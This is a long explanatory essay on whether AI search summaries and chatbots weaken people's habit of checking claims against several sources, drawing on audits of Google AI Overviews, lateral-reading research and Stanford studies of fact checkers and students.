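# Do AI-generated summaries erode the source-comparison skills that catch errors?

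## Source comparison, AI summaries and what erosion would mean

Source comparison means checking a claim against several independent sources before accepting it. For example, someone who reads that a supplement cures insomnia might look up what a hospital and a drug regulator have published about it. For most of the web's history, search engines returned a ranked list of pages and left users to choose among them and compare them. In 2024 Google began putting a written answer above that list, and chatbots such as ChatGPT often give an answer with no list.

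An AI summary is an answer that a language model writes, either from web pages it has just retrieved or from what it learned in training. A single-answer interface shows one of these answers first and either lists its sources after it or leaves them out. The worry is that people who use these interfaces may stop comparing sources, get worse at it, or never learn how. People often treat these as one problem, though each could happen without the others.

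### Reading down and reading across

Teachers of online research distinguish two ways of judging an unfamiliar page. Vertical reading means staying on the page and looking at its text, design and description of itself. The Digital Inquiry Group, formerly the Stanford History Education Group, warns in its school lesson *Lateral Reading vs. Vertical Reading* that a site's address, look and content are poor guides to whether it deserves trust. Lateral reading means leaving the page to find out from other sources who is behind it and whether its claims hold. The group learned this method by watching professional fact checkers, according to *Teaching Lateral Reading*. It has also built tests of what it calls civic online reasoning, the wider ability to search for and judge online information on public matters.

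*What "Reading Laterally" Means* (Caulfield and Conlin, 2019) describes lateral readers as keeping several tabs open, searching for the author and the site's owner, and looking at pages that link to the site and pages it links to. They want to know the site's perspective, and whether it has an editorial process or a reputation that would justify relying on its facts. Lateral reading therefore differs from source comparison in starting from a page rather than a claim, but the two overlap heavily in practice, because the quickest way to test a page is often to see whether anyone else supports its claims.

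### A bump on the head

Suppose a small child has bumped her head, and her mother has heard that parents must keep a child awake afterwards. She looks this up on a search engine that returns only links.

The search engine makes the first selection by ranking the pages, and studies of search behaviour suggest that many users consider only the first three to five results. Still, the mother can see several publishers' names, titles and extracts side by side. She might open a parenting blog that repeats the advice. If she reads vertically, she notices the tidy layout and the photograph of a doctor, and stops there without comparing sources. If she reads laterally, she opens a second tab to find out who runs the blog, then looks for the same advice on a hospital's page and a national health service's page. She is comparing the sources herself, so if the pages conflict, she sees the conflict and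 has to settle it or ring a doctor.

With an AI summary the sequence changes. A real case comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, who put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. In one of them a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child's bump on the head. Google's answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, and none of the pages it cited contained that instruction. (The finding concerns support only. The advice may or may not be medically sound.)

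Here Google's system picked the pages. If anything compared them, it was the system, and the parent could not see it happen. She saw a few paragraphs, which averaged about 280 words in this audit, and usually some links. She could not see which pages the system had retrieved but not used, or whether any of them disagreed. The advice about keeping the child awake came in the answer to a different question, so she had no particular reason to be suspicious of it.

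She can still check the summary in two ways, which are easy to confuse. She could open the cited pages to see whether the summary matches its own sources, and in this case that would have exposed the gap. But Google's system chose those pages, so a match is weak evidence that the advice is right. She could also search for the claim separately and read pages the summary did not rely on, which is true source comparison. The ordinary results do offer her different material. Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five results for the same question. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited health pages slightly less credible than the ordinary results, while Xu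 and colleagues rated the cited sites more credible.

Reading the summary more closely will not help her much. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a paper arguing that buildings should do away with stairs. The result had a thesis, orderly sections and references to three well-known organisations. Only one of the references existed as listed, and it did not argue against stairs, but vertical reading could not have revealed either problem.

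Laflen also describes a student who asked ChatGPT to define "end of use", a term from the electronic-waste trade. The student knew nothing about the subject and saw no problem with the answer until she compared it with definitions from other sites. She then realised that ChatGPT had largely described a related term, "end of life".

### How Google builds an answer, and where it can go wrong

Google's description of its procedure may help explain where the sentence about keeping the child awake came from. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes that description at length. Simplified, the procedure has three stages.

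1. Google's ordinary ranking system retrieves pages, and extracts from them go to a language model. The model may also run related searches of its own, a technique called query fan-out. Google gives the example of a person asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for whom the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.
2. The model composes an answer from the retrieved material. Engineers call the combination of these first two stages retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.
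3. The system attaches links to pages that support the text, and chooses which of them to display and where.

Errors can enter at every stage. At the first, the system may fetch a bad page. Soon after the 2024 launch, a search for how many rocks a person should eat produced an answer based on a satirical article from The Onion, which a geological software company had republished. According to Google's account, reported by 9to5Google, the summary linked to one of the few sites that had addressed the question. A reader who checked the link would have found that the page matched the summary.

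At the second stage the model may misread a good page. Xu and colleagues broke the summaries in their sample into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. One summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while the cited coverage described a loop around it without entering orbit. In an example more directly related to source comparison, two cited sources disagreed on whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024. Anyone with both pages open would have noticed the conflict, but the summary gave 2024 without mentioning the other date.

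The third stage is the least clear. The link beside a sentence may not be where the sentence came from. Agnoli and colleagues raise the possibility that the model sometimes writes first, drawing on its training, and that the system then looks for pages that fit. They could not test this directly, but they found that summaries without citations scored about as well against physicians' marking criteria as summaries with them, which is consistent with the retrieved pages contributing little. The head-bump advice could have come from the model's training or from a retrieved page that the system did not cite, and the parent cannot tell which. Estimates of how common such gaps between text and cited source are range from 11% of claims in Xu and colleagues' general sample to over 40% of cited statements in the health audit.

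To make sources easier to reach, Google announced changes to how links appear in Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (May 2026), including more links close to the text they support and previews on desktop computers. These changes make it easier to compare a summary with its own sources, but they help less when a reader needs pages the system left out.

Who is responsible for checking a summary is also a legal question. Two publishers in Munich sued Google over summaries that accused them of dubious business practices. Google argued that users could verify such statements by following the links. Android Authority reported that the court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

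### Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

Three products produce AI summaries of web material, and a study of one does not automatically apply to the others.

An AI Overview is the summary that Google places above the ordinary results on many of its search pages. It appears without the user asking for it, and according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, users can't turn it off, though they can scroll past it. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches.

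AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search that users have to open themselves. It takes follow-up questions and remembers earlier ones. It started in March 2025 as an experiment for volunteers, and by October 2026 it accounted for 6.8% of searches in a dataset from the analytics firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). In *AI features and your website*, Google recommends it for queries that need "complex comparisons", so part of its purpose is to compare things for the user.

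Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and the standalone Gemini app, are separate products that people go to deliberately. They may search the web before answering or answer from training alone, in which case there may be no sources to open. Laflen's students worked with ChatGPT definitions that came without sources.

The boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode is getting thinner. Since May 2026, every Overview has had an "Ask Anything" box under it, and typing in the box takes the user into AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* that Google was testing a version in August that shows the fuller, AI Mode style of answer straight away. A 2025 experiment on short Overviews with the link list in plain view may therefore have tested a screen that fewer people now see.

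### Three kinds of erosion

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work, such as remembering or comparing, to an outside aid. A shopping list offloads memory, and a calculator offloads arithmetic. The parent who accepts a summary has offloaded the comparison of sources, which may be sensible, since a right answer saves her ten minutes while her child is crying. Offloading a task is different from losing the ability to do it, and much of the argument about AI summaries is about how often offloading leads to that loss.

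Researchers measure zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results. They also measure overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer when one could have found out that it was wrong, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers notice and reject. Both describe people who have the AI answer in front of them. Unaided skill is how well someone judges new claims without AI. A person may click less without losing any unaided skill. She may also have a very low catch rate because a fluent answer made her less careful, yet judge claims well the next day without AI.

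Erosion could take three forms. The mildest is disuse, where people keep the skill but stop using it. A retired librarian who used to open four pages on any medical question might now read only the summary, yet still be able to check a claim as well as ever. The natural evidence is logs of which pages people open with and without a summary, ideally with summaries assigned at random. Fewer clicks are no loss when the search is for a film's running time, which needs no second source, and a single click on a cited page is not yet a comparison. The most telling count would be how often people open two or more independent sources on a claim that is in doubt. People who have lost the skill also open fewer pages, so showing disuse requires evidence that unaided skill has held up.

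Decay is the loss of a skill that someone once had. Imagine a student who learns lateral reading in her first year at university, leans on AI summaries for the next two, and then does worse than before when she has to judge unfamiliar claims without AI. Showing this takes a before-and-after test with the AI switched off both times. If the AI stays on, the test measures reliance on the answer and leaves the skill underneath unexamined. The second test needs new claims, or people will remember the old ones. It also needs a comparison group who used AI less, since scores can slip for other reasons, such as harder questions or a duller afternoon. To take invented figures, suppose the AI group falls from 60 to 52 points and the comparison group from 60 to 57. The estimated effect of AI use is the difference between the two changes:

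(52 − 60) − (57 − 60) = −5 points.

AI did not cause the loss of the other three points. If people were randomly assigned to the groups, the five points are hard to attribute to anything but AI. If people chose their own group, those who were already losing interest in checking may have been more likely to choose AI. The time between the tests also matters, because a drop after an hour with a chatbot could be due to tiredness or a temporary change of habit. People who could barely compare sources at the start cannot show much decline, however long the study runs.

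The third form, non-acquisition, affects people who never had the skill. An eleven-year-old whose first searches all return a finished answer may never learn that two respectable pages can disagree, or what to do when they do. The before-and-after test for decay would miss this child, who has no earlier skill to lose and whose score might even rise a little with age. A study that follows learners over several years would reveal the problem by comparing how fast their unaided skill grows with more and with less exposure to AI summaries. Finding the less exposed group will be hard, because Common Sense Media reports that 75% of American teens and tweens already use the AI answers in search results, and the feature can't be turned off. Researchers may have to build a search engine without AI answers for the children they study.

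## The main views and where they part

People who write about AI summaries disagree about what readers lose by using them. Four positions are common, and some people hold more than one. Sam Wineburg, the Stanford education researcher who co-founded the Digital Inquiry Group, makes the best-known case that AI threatens people's ability to check claims. But his own research is a main reason to doubt that many people had that ability. Mike Caulfield, his co-author on *Verified*, a book about checking online claims, now teaches students to do much of their checking inside an AI system.

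### Erosion

The worry predates ChatGPT. In March 2022, when Google researchers were proposing to rebuild search around language models, Shah and Bender (2022) argued in *Situating Search* that reducing the back-and-forth between searchers and results can damage verification and information literacy. Emily Bender gave an example in an interview published by the University of Washington (2022). She and a friend had waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse, who could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender said a website that simply gave her links would have made the different plans easy to spot. The answer they acted on, even if true, left out a choice they did not know they had to make.

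Wineburg and Nadav Ziv, a researcher at the Digital Inquiry Group, have since put the case to teachers and the general public in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (2024), which argues against the common advice that students should doubt an AI answer when something in it sounds fishy. One of them had asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. In fact nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. A student who doesn't already know this has no reason to be suspicious, and students are in school to learn what they don't yet know. A newer chatbot may well get Lexington right, but the argument holds as long as some errors remain and they sound like the rest of the answer.

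The full argument has five premises, and different writers supply different ones.

1. Comparing sources is a skill that people acquire and keep by doing it.
2. A page of links gave people regular occasions to do it, because they had to choose among publishers and sometimes met two that disagreed.
3. An AI summary removes most of those occasions. The reader gets an answer without choosing anything, and usually stops there.
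4. Fluent, confident prose also removes the signs that used to make a reader stop and check.
5. Nothing else in ordinary life supplies the missing practice.

If all five hold, people who had the skill lose it, children never learn it, and both accept more wrong answers.

*How AI is quietly distorting academic enquiry* (Myers, 2026) is mainly about the lost occasions to compare sources. Cayce Myers, who teaches public relations at Virginia Tech, grants that search results were never neutral, since companies could pay for placement. But students had to weigh the links and choose among them, and he fears that a single coherent answer removes both that effort and the habit of enquiry. Ziv and Wineburg (2025) describe an advertisement for Perplexity, an AI search company, that presents the same loss of effort as a benefit. The actor Lee Jung-jae, trapped in a hallway, has to say how to get coffee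 stains out of a white shirt. Google's results overwhelm him, but Perplexity gives him the answer he needs in one sentence, with no links. Ziv and Wineburg object that AI too often "amputates information from its source", and they add that people often don't click through even when there are links.

*AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student said, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask," and another liked the detail. Neither remark was about where the information came from. Drawing on a paper by OpenAI researchers, Wineburg and Ziv attribute the confident tone to training in which a chatbot that admits ignorance scores no better than one that gives a wrong answer.

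This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the Digital Inquiry Group's own lessons against judging a page by its looks. If sloppy design was never a reliable warning, readers lose little when it disappears. They lose more when they can't see the publisher's name, which they need to start reading laterally, or see that two pages disagree.

Myers also worries more about emphasis than about falsehood. He writes that an AI answer can be "selectively right". Suppose a student is researching a university that has thousands of unremarkable reviews and one very angry one. He argues that a list of links might bury the angry review, whereas a summary may feature it because it stands out, and the student then builds a project on an exception. He gives no data on how often this happens. If it is common, checking each sentence against its cited page would not help, because each sentence would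 match its source.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab make the most direct claim that the skill itself fades. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) report that people who discussed news items with a persuasive chatbot over four weeks became worse at judging new items alone, though the study had no comparison group without AI. They suggest that participants learned to trust the chatbot to verify claims and so scrutinized suspicious ones less themselves. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compares this with familiar accounts of calculators weakening arithmetic, satellite navigation weakening the sense of direction, and doctors becoming worse at finding cancer unaided after using AI.

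Pattie Maes, the senior researcher on the study, told MIT News that people who delegate their thinking won't get better at that kind of problem. Strictly speaking, she was describing people who fail to learn a skill, while the paper's main result concerns a decline in skills people already have. Myers also mixes the two. He warns that we may "slowly forget how to think without it", but most of his examples are students who skip a step they have not yet learned.

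### Little to erode

Perhaps few people ever had the skill of comparing sources. Ziv and Wineburg concede that long before AI answers, many users left judgements of credibility to Google and clicked on higher results even when lower ones were more relevant. In one of their own group's studies, college students accepted answers without asking who was behind them, which Ziv and Wineburg liken to blind trust in an AI summary. Wineburg told Hess, in *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?*, that students from middle school to college had turned out "just as confused as the rest of us". The Digital Inquiry Group quotes him as seeing "no indication" that students have the skills to check a language model's answer.

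Caulfield, who has taught people to check claims since about 2010, gives an even lower estimate. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he tells readers that anyone who looks for context on a claim has done more than 95% of the population, and anyone who looks for evidence on both sides has done more than 99%. He gives no source for these figures and probably means them as encouragement, but they suggest he thinks checking is rare. Schools have not done much to make it more common. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Social media gullibility*, Wineburg cites a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18 in which only 39% said anyone had taught them to evaluate the claims they saw on social media.

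A second argument for this view is that people had already lost occasions to compare sources before AI summaries appeared. Google was putting direct answers and extracts above its links years before AI Overviews, as MIT Technology Review (2022) noted. In the same article, Chirag Shah, Bender's co-author, said that users already trusted search results uncritically, although he thought conversational language would make this worse.

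Social media may have done more than AI summaries to erode source comparison. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield describes platforms that demote posts with outside links, newspapers that have gone behind paywalls, and short videos that spread claims without sources. He led a team that studied how news of the October 2023 attack on Israel reached people on Twitter. Over three days, posts about the attack from the six most-followed news organisations drew 112 million views. Posts from the top seven Twitter-only accounts, nearly all of which shared unsourced material, drew 1.6 billion. People who relied on those accounts for news were already not comparing publishers.

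None of these writers goes as far as the strongest version of this view, which is that people used to glance at the top search result, now glance at the AI summary above it, and have lost nothing of value. Wineburg draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because students lack the skill of comparing sources, he argues, schools should teach it before they hand out chatbots. He told Hess that letting children loose on AI without search skills is like framing a house before pouring the foundation.

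There are good reasons to doubt the bold version. Even if the average is low, a minority of librarians, journalists and well-taught students may compare sources well and could lose the skill. People who clicked only the top result also still saw a page with a publisher's name on it and could easily go back to other pages. More important, Ziv and Wineburg report that a few hours of instruction make people substantially better at judging online content. If so, the low baseline partly reflects a lack of teaching. It is a strong reply to the fear that existing skills will decay, but AI summaries could still keep people from acquiring a skill they were capable of learning.

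### Substitution

Some who accept that people compare sources badly conclude that machines should do more of the comparing. Google offered to do this when it launched AI Overviews. In *Generative AI in Search* (2024), Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, told people who want a quick answer and have no time to piece the information together that "Search will do the work for you."

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) is the company's fullest statement of its view. It credits query fan-out with giving AI Mode more breadth and depth than a traditional search. It also says Overviews are designed to show only information that high-quality web results support, with a stricter standard for questions where bad information could do serious harm. For many of those questions, Overviews also tell people when to consult an expert or verify what they have read. This is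 an attractive alternative to looking at the first three to five results and opening one, since the system can read twenty pages in the time a person takes to read one headline.

Google denies that this turns people away from the web. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, accepts that someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click on anything. For other questions, she writes, the AI answer gives "the lay of the land" and people click to go deeper. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises an April 2026 interview in which she said that the clicks Google loses are mostly "bounce" clicks, where a user opens a page, gets one fact and leaves. She said that people who meant to spend five minutes reading an article still want to read it. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz,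 2026) reports that by November 2026 she was contrasting web pages that only give the time zone in Japan, which she said nobody needs any more, with fashion blogs that people read for the writers' opinions. If she is right, most of the lost visits would not have involved comparing sources.

Outsiders have had trouble testing this, because Google has not released the underlying data. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, makes that complaint on behalf of publishers and cites a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen that found no sign of the better clicks. Even good data on click quality would miss some source comparison, because Reid counts a click as good when the user doesn't quickly return to the results. If a lateral reader opened a page, saw who publishes it and went straight back to look for a better one, that visit would count as a bad click.

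Google acknowledges that AI comparisons can go wrong in several ways. If most of the web leans one way on a topic, the answer in AI Mode may lean that way too. When asked to compare two things, the system may treat them as equivalent when they aren't. It may also give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", as ordinary search can. Someone who wants an iguana will probably ask only the first question. Google also warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that AI responses may include mistakes.

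Caulfield's version of substitution asks more of the reader. In 2017 he devised SIFT, a checking routine that librarians and teachers now use widely: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Caulfield expects that within about two years most of the links people meet will reach them through a language model. He calls this a cultural loss of "staggering proportions", but thinks teachers have to prepare students for the web that exists. His draft revision, "SIFT for AI", begins with putting the claim into an AI system. The student then asks for the evidence, requests better sources, and finally opens the cited pages to see whether the system has represented them fairly. The last instruction is to "get out of the LLM to check the LLM". (Google paid for some of the earlier work on which the draft builds. Caulfield discloses this and says it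 did not influence him.)

The distinctive step is asking for evidence. Caulfield demonstrates it with a social media post that blamed a company, Bowlero, for the decline of bowling leagues. He pasted the post into Google's AI Mode, deliberately didn't read the answer, and then asked for the evidence for and against the idea that Bowlero was bad for league play. The first answer had opened by largely restating the post's claim. The second gave both the critics' case and the company's defence, which included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual play might bring in about $60,000, compared with $50,000 from a league's 36-week season. Many of the citations led to Reddit, so he would want to trace those figures before relying on them. When he asked about league play without first pasting in the post, the answer seemed to be aimed at someone deciding where to go bowling.

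Caulfield says he ran more than a thousand tests of this kind and graded the answers with his own automated rater. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer, and requests for evidence were the most useful for his purposes. Caulfield's newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, adds that many apparent errors in search-assisted models are investigations that somebody stopped too soon. It also reports, from a very small test, that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes another of Caulfield's cases, in which AI Mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but sometimes accepted it as true. The follow-up was a request for the evidence for and against a photograph showing a woman named Shirley Slade. The model was non-committal at first but eventually concluded firmly that the photograph was a fake.

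These tests measure the quality of answers, not what readers do with them, and a second answer from the same system is not an independent source. *Media literacy is changing*, an article on the British higher education site Wonkhe, describes a hypothetical case in which people check an AI-written Facebook post with an AI designed to make them feel clever, and warns that this would make online information even less trustworthy. Caulfield answers this objection by telling readers to leave the system as the last step, so a reader who skips that step has not really used his method.

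Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* addresses the objection that the method offloads the thinking it is supposed to teach. It describes a class exercise about a study that appeared to show that chocolate improves memory. Students trace the study and find that its highlights mention flavanols, a group of plant compounds, but not chocolate. Each student then words a claim and asks the AI for a table of the evidence, with rebuttals and a rating of its strength. In pairs, students discuss which evidence persuades them and what to look into next. Caulfield argues that no beginner could have produced that table, but that beginners can verify and weigh what is in it. He compares the AI's contribution to a preliminary map, and expects students who use such maps under guidance to become able to do the work on their own. He has not yet tested this prediction, and says he lacks the resources to try the revised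 method properly.

Google's version of substitution has an advantage that is easy to miss: readers can come out ahead even if they catch fewer errors. The share of questions on which a reader ends up believing something false is roughly

error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader working from links meets a wrong answer 20% of the time and catches 40% of those, so she is misled on 12% of questions. If summaries are wrong 10% of the time and she catches only 10% of the errors, she is misled on 9%, which is an improvement even though she checks far less carefully. If summaries are wrong 15% of the time, she is misled on 13.5%, which is worse than with links. The case for summaries therefore depends on how accurate they are compared with what the same reader would have found herself, and a low catch rate alone does not refute it.

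Google's version is for people who read the answer and stop, while Caulfield's is for people who ask a second question and later open a source, which he reckons hardly anyone does. Wineburg and Ziv are closer to Caulfield than their warnings suggest. In a passage that cites his work, they call AI a potentially "powerful contextualization portal" for people who know how fallible it is and how to question it.

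### It depends on design

The MIT researchers who reported the decline don't think it was inevitable. They told MIT News that whether an AI system acts as a coach or a crutch depends on how it talks to people. Valdemar Danry, one of the two lead authors, thinks direct answers encourage reliance, while questions get people to work out for themselves what is true. He admits that asking questions is slower and takes more effort. Rani and colleagues therefore want systems that enhance human reasoning instead of replacing it, though the chatbot they tested was built to persuade.

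Other supporters of this view care more about how the screen displays sources. An early proposal from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argues that people take for granted how reliably ordinary web search shows where information comes from. Readers can then decide which sources to trust and go to them for context. In the proposal's example, a reader given the date of Stanford's founding would judge it differently if it came from Wikipedia than if it came from The Onion. Even a correct date benefits from context, because the university was founded in 1885 but enrolled no students until 1891.

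*Seeing to Think?* (2026) pursues the same idea in conversational systems, where users have to recognise uncertainty, compare evidence and decide when to look further. It notes that many researchers have studied whether people trust such systems, but fewer have observed how people use the sources during a long task such as building an argument. Caulfield takes a similar approach in *projects*, describing Deep Background, a long set of instructions that directs a language model to search for conflicting sources and sort the evidence but leaves the conclusion to the researcher.

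The parent whose child has bumped her head could get several kinds of answer. One system might tell the parent to keep the child awake. A second, built on the same model, might say that some parenting sites give this advice, name the hospitals that say something different, and link to both. A third might ask the parent which kind of source she would trust on this and why. The third would probably teach her the most, but she would reasonably hate it at that moment. A system designed to protect source-comparison skills may have to distinguish a classroom from an emergency, or let users choose which kind of answer they get.

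Another difficulty is who would build a product that makes people work. According to Search Engine Land, Reid told Bloomberg that one important sign Google watches is whether people come to search more often. That measure does not obviously favour such a product, and Perplexity's advertisement shows how easily a competitor can sell one that spares people the work. Displaying sources is also not enough if readers ignore them. Radsch reports that in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the citations inside Overviews attracted only a small share of clicks.

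The view that the effect depends on design is also hard to disprove. If one study finds harm and another finds none, its supporters can say the tools were designed differently. The view becomes testable only when they name a design feature, predict its effect, and test people afterwards without the AI.

### Five questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could settle.

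1. How well did people compare sources before AI summaries, and how often? Decay on any large scale requires that a fair number of people had the skill. Non-acquisition requires less, only that some young people were picking it up from lessons or from ordinary searching. Those who think there is little to erode need poor performance almost everywhere. That would also help the case for substitution, since it makes the human reader easier to beat. Supporters of better design can live with either answer, though a low baseline means that design must build a skill as well as protect one.

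2. Do people visit fewer sources when a summary appears? The erosion argument needs a clear yes, and it needs some of the lost visits to be ones in which people would have compared pages. If nearly all of them were single clicks on the top result, the sceptics about erosion can accept the same fall. Google needs the losses to be mainly quick lookups. Caulfield can accept fewer visits overall as long as people still open the pages that matter. On the design view, the number should change noticeably with the way a screen presents its sources.

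3. How often are AI answers wrong, and do readers notice? Someone who fears erosion expects enough errors to matter and a lower catch rate than the same readers would achieve with links. Someone who sees little to erode expects a low catch rate with either. For substitution to work, readers must end up with fewer false beliefs than they would have had on their own, however few errors they catch. Design should raise the catch rate without making people reject correct answers as well.

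4. Does unaided judgement get worse after people have used AI help? Experiments on offloading other mental work bear on this, as do the few that test how people judge claims. Erosion in its strict sense stands or falls here, and needs a decline relative to people who used less AI. The little-to-erode view predicts no fall worth measuring. Google's case could survive a decline if accurate summaries were always available, but Caulfield's hope for his classroom method requires an improvement. Danry's distinction between telling and asking predicts a decline after the first and little or none after the second.

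5. Can design or teaching keep people comparing sources? The design view needs a yes that holds for ordinary users outside the laboratory. Wineburg needs a yes for teaching, because his remedy for erosion is a few hours of lessons, and so does Caulfield, whose method is useless to people who never learn it. Google's offer to do the work for people doesn't depend on the answer. A yes would be most awkward for anyone who takes comfort in the low baseline, since it would mean that people could have had the skill all along.

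## How well people compared sources before AI summaries

Most of the evidence on how well people compared sources before AI summaries comes from Sam Wineburg's research group at Stanford. The group watched experts check unfamiliar websites, tested thousands of students, and then tried to teach students what the best experts did. It designed both the lessons and most of the tests, which is a reason for caution when the lessons raise the scores. Nearly all the data date from 2015 to 2022, so they are a baseline, and people tested today might do better or worse.

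### Fact checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact checkers, ten academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (2017), because he and McGrew had chosen people they expected to be good at this. Participants thought aloud as they worked. At the start of each task, the researchers reminded them that they could open new tabs and leave the page.

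One task began with an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and cut jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which says it sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's site mentions the firm, so vertical reading, which stays within a site, could not uncover the connection.

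In another task, participants read articles about bullying on the websites of two medical organisations with similar names and judged how far they could trust each one. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

The task closest to source comparison gave participants five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of nine California students who sued the state over teacher tenure. The bill was more than a million dollars, and David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had paid it. Full marks required a reputable source and a second source that confirmed it.

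| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced the wage site to Berman and Company | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average score for judging the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Average score on the lawsuit question (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
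| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The figures in the first row overstate how well the historians and students did on their own. After five minutes, a researcher told anyone who had not reached the institute's own site that someone else paid for minimumwage.com, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Six historians and four-fifths of the students needed this prompt, so at least five of the ten students who got as far as Berman did so only after receiving it. Before the prompt, 80% of students had spent no time on who was behind the site. Some of them were clearly able to find out but weren't in the habit of checking.

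The fact checkers were fast because they read little. One of them looked at the wage article for six seconds before opening the site's "About" page. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, found its description of itself unhelpful, and searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry that called the institute a front group, then followed a quotation in it to a National Public Radio story to see whether it was accurate. All of this took a little over two minutes.

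Historians have long training in asking who wrote a document and why, but most of the ten historians didn't apply it to the websites. Seven mentioned the references at the foot of the College's article, generally as a reason to trust it. Half of the historians wouldn't say which of the two medical sites was more reliable. 60% of the students chose the College, often because they liked its layout or its scientific look.

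On the lawsuit question, the students were quickest and the fact checkers slowest. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site created by a teachers' union, and stopped there. A fact checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page, skipped the sites run by parties to the dispute, and confirmed Wikipedia's account in the *Washington Post*. She took 16 seconds longer than the student, and both found the right name. Comparing sources did not improve the answer here, but the scoring still rewarded it. That is reasonable, since the next partisan site might be wrong, but it means the scores on this task partly measure method rather than accuracy.

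The groups were small, and two of the ten historians worked much like the fact checkers. Wineburg and McGrew accept that a sample two or three times as large might have given different results. They also chose the websites themselves, and some of those sites conceal who runs them. The study is good evidence that a fast, effective way of checking exists and that intelligent, highly educated people often lack it, but it doesn't show how common the skill was among the public.

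### What students could do

The group's tests of ordinary students gave worse results. For *Evaluating Information* (2016), the Stanford History Education Group collected 7,804 responses to 56 tasks in 12 states. (Stanford News later mistakenly described this as 7,804 students.) The group summed up young people's reasoning about online information as "bleak".

More than three-quarters of middle school pupils who looked at the homepage of the magazine *Slate* recognised an ordinary advertisement and an ordinary news story. But more than 80% took an item marked "sponsored content" for news, including some who had noticed the label. High school students saw a post with a photograph of misshapen daisies and a caption blaming the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Fewer than 20% questioned where the post or the photograph came from, and nearly 40% thought it was strong evidence about conditions near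 the nuclear plant. Another quarter rejected it as evidence, but only because it showed flowers and no other plants or animals.

Older students also evaluated minimumwage.com. Only 9% of high school students in an advanced history course and 7% of college students recognized that it was deceptive. The college students came from six universities and worked without an observer or a prompt, so their result is probably a better guide to unprompted habit than the 40% in the laboratory. It isn't a national estimate, because the group recruited schools largely through its own network of teachers. The youngest pupils worked from printed screenshots, so their results don't show whether they would have left the page.

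The later national study, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), fixed both problems. It gave 3,446 high school students six tasks and a live internet connection. The sample matched the demographic profile of American high school students and, according to the News Literacy Project's *Study*, covered 16 school districts in 14 states. The results for the main tasks were as follows.

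- **A climate website.** Students judged co2science.org, which a group with fossil fuel funding runs. Fewer than 2% of answers earned the top rating and more than 96% the lowest.
- **A video of ballot stuffing.** An anonymous Facebook post presented Russian footage as fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries. Of the students, 52% called it strong evidence of fraud in the United States. Three students out of 3,446 found the original video.
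- **Advertisements on a homepage.** Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on *Slate*'s homepage.
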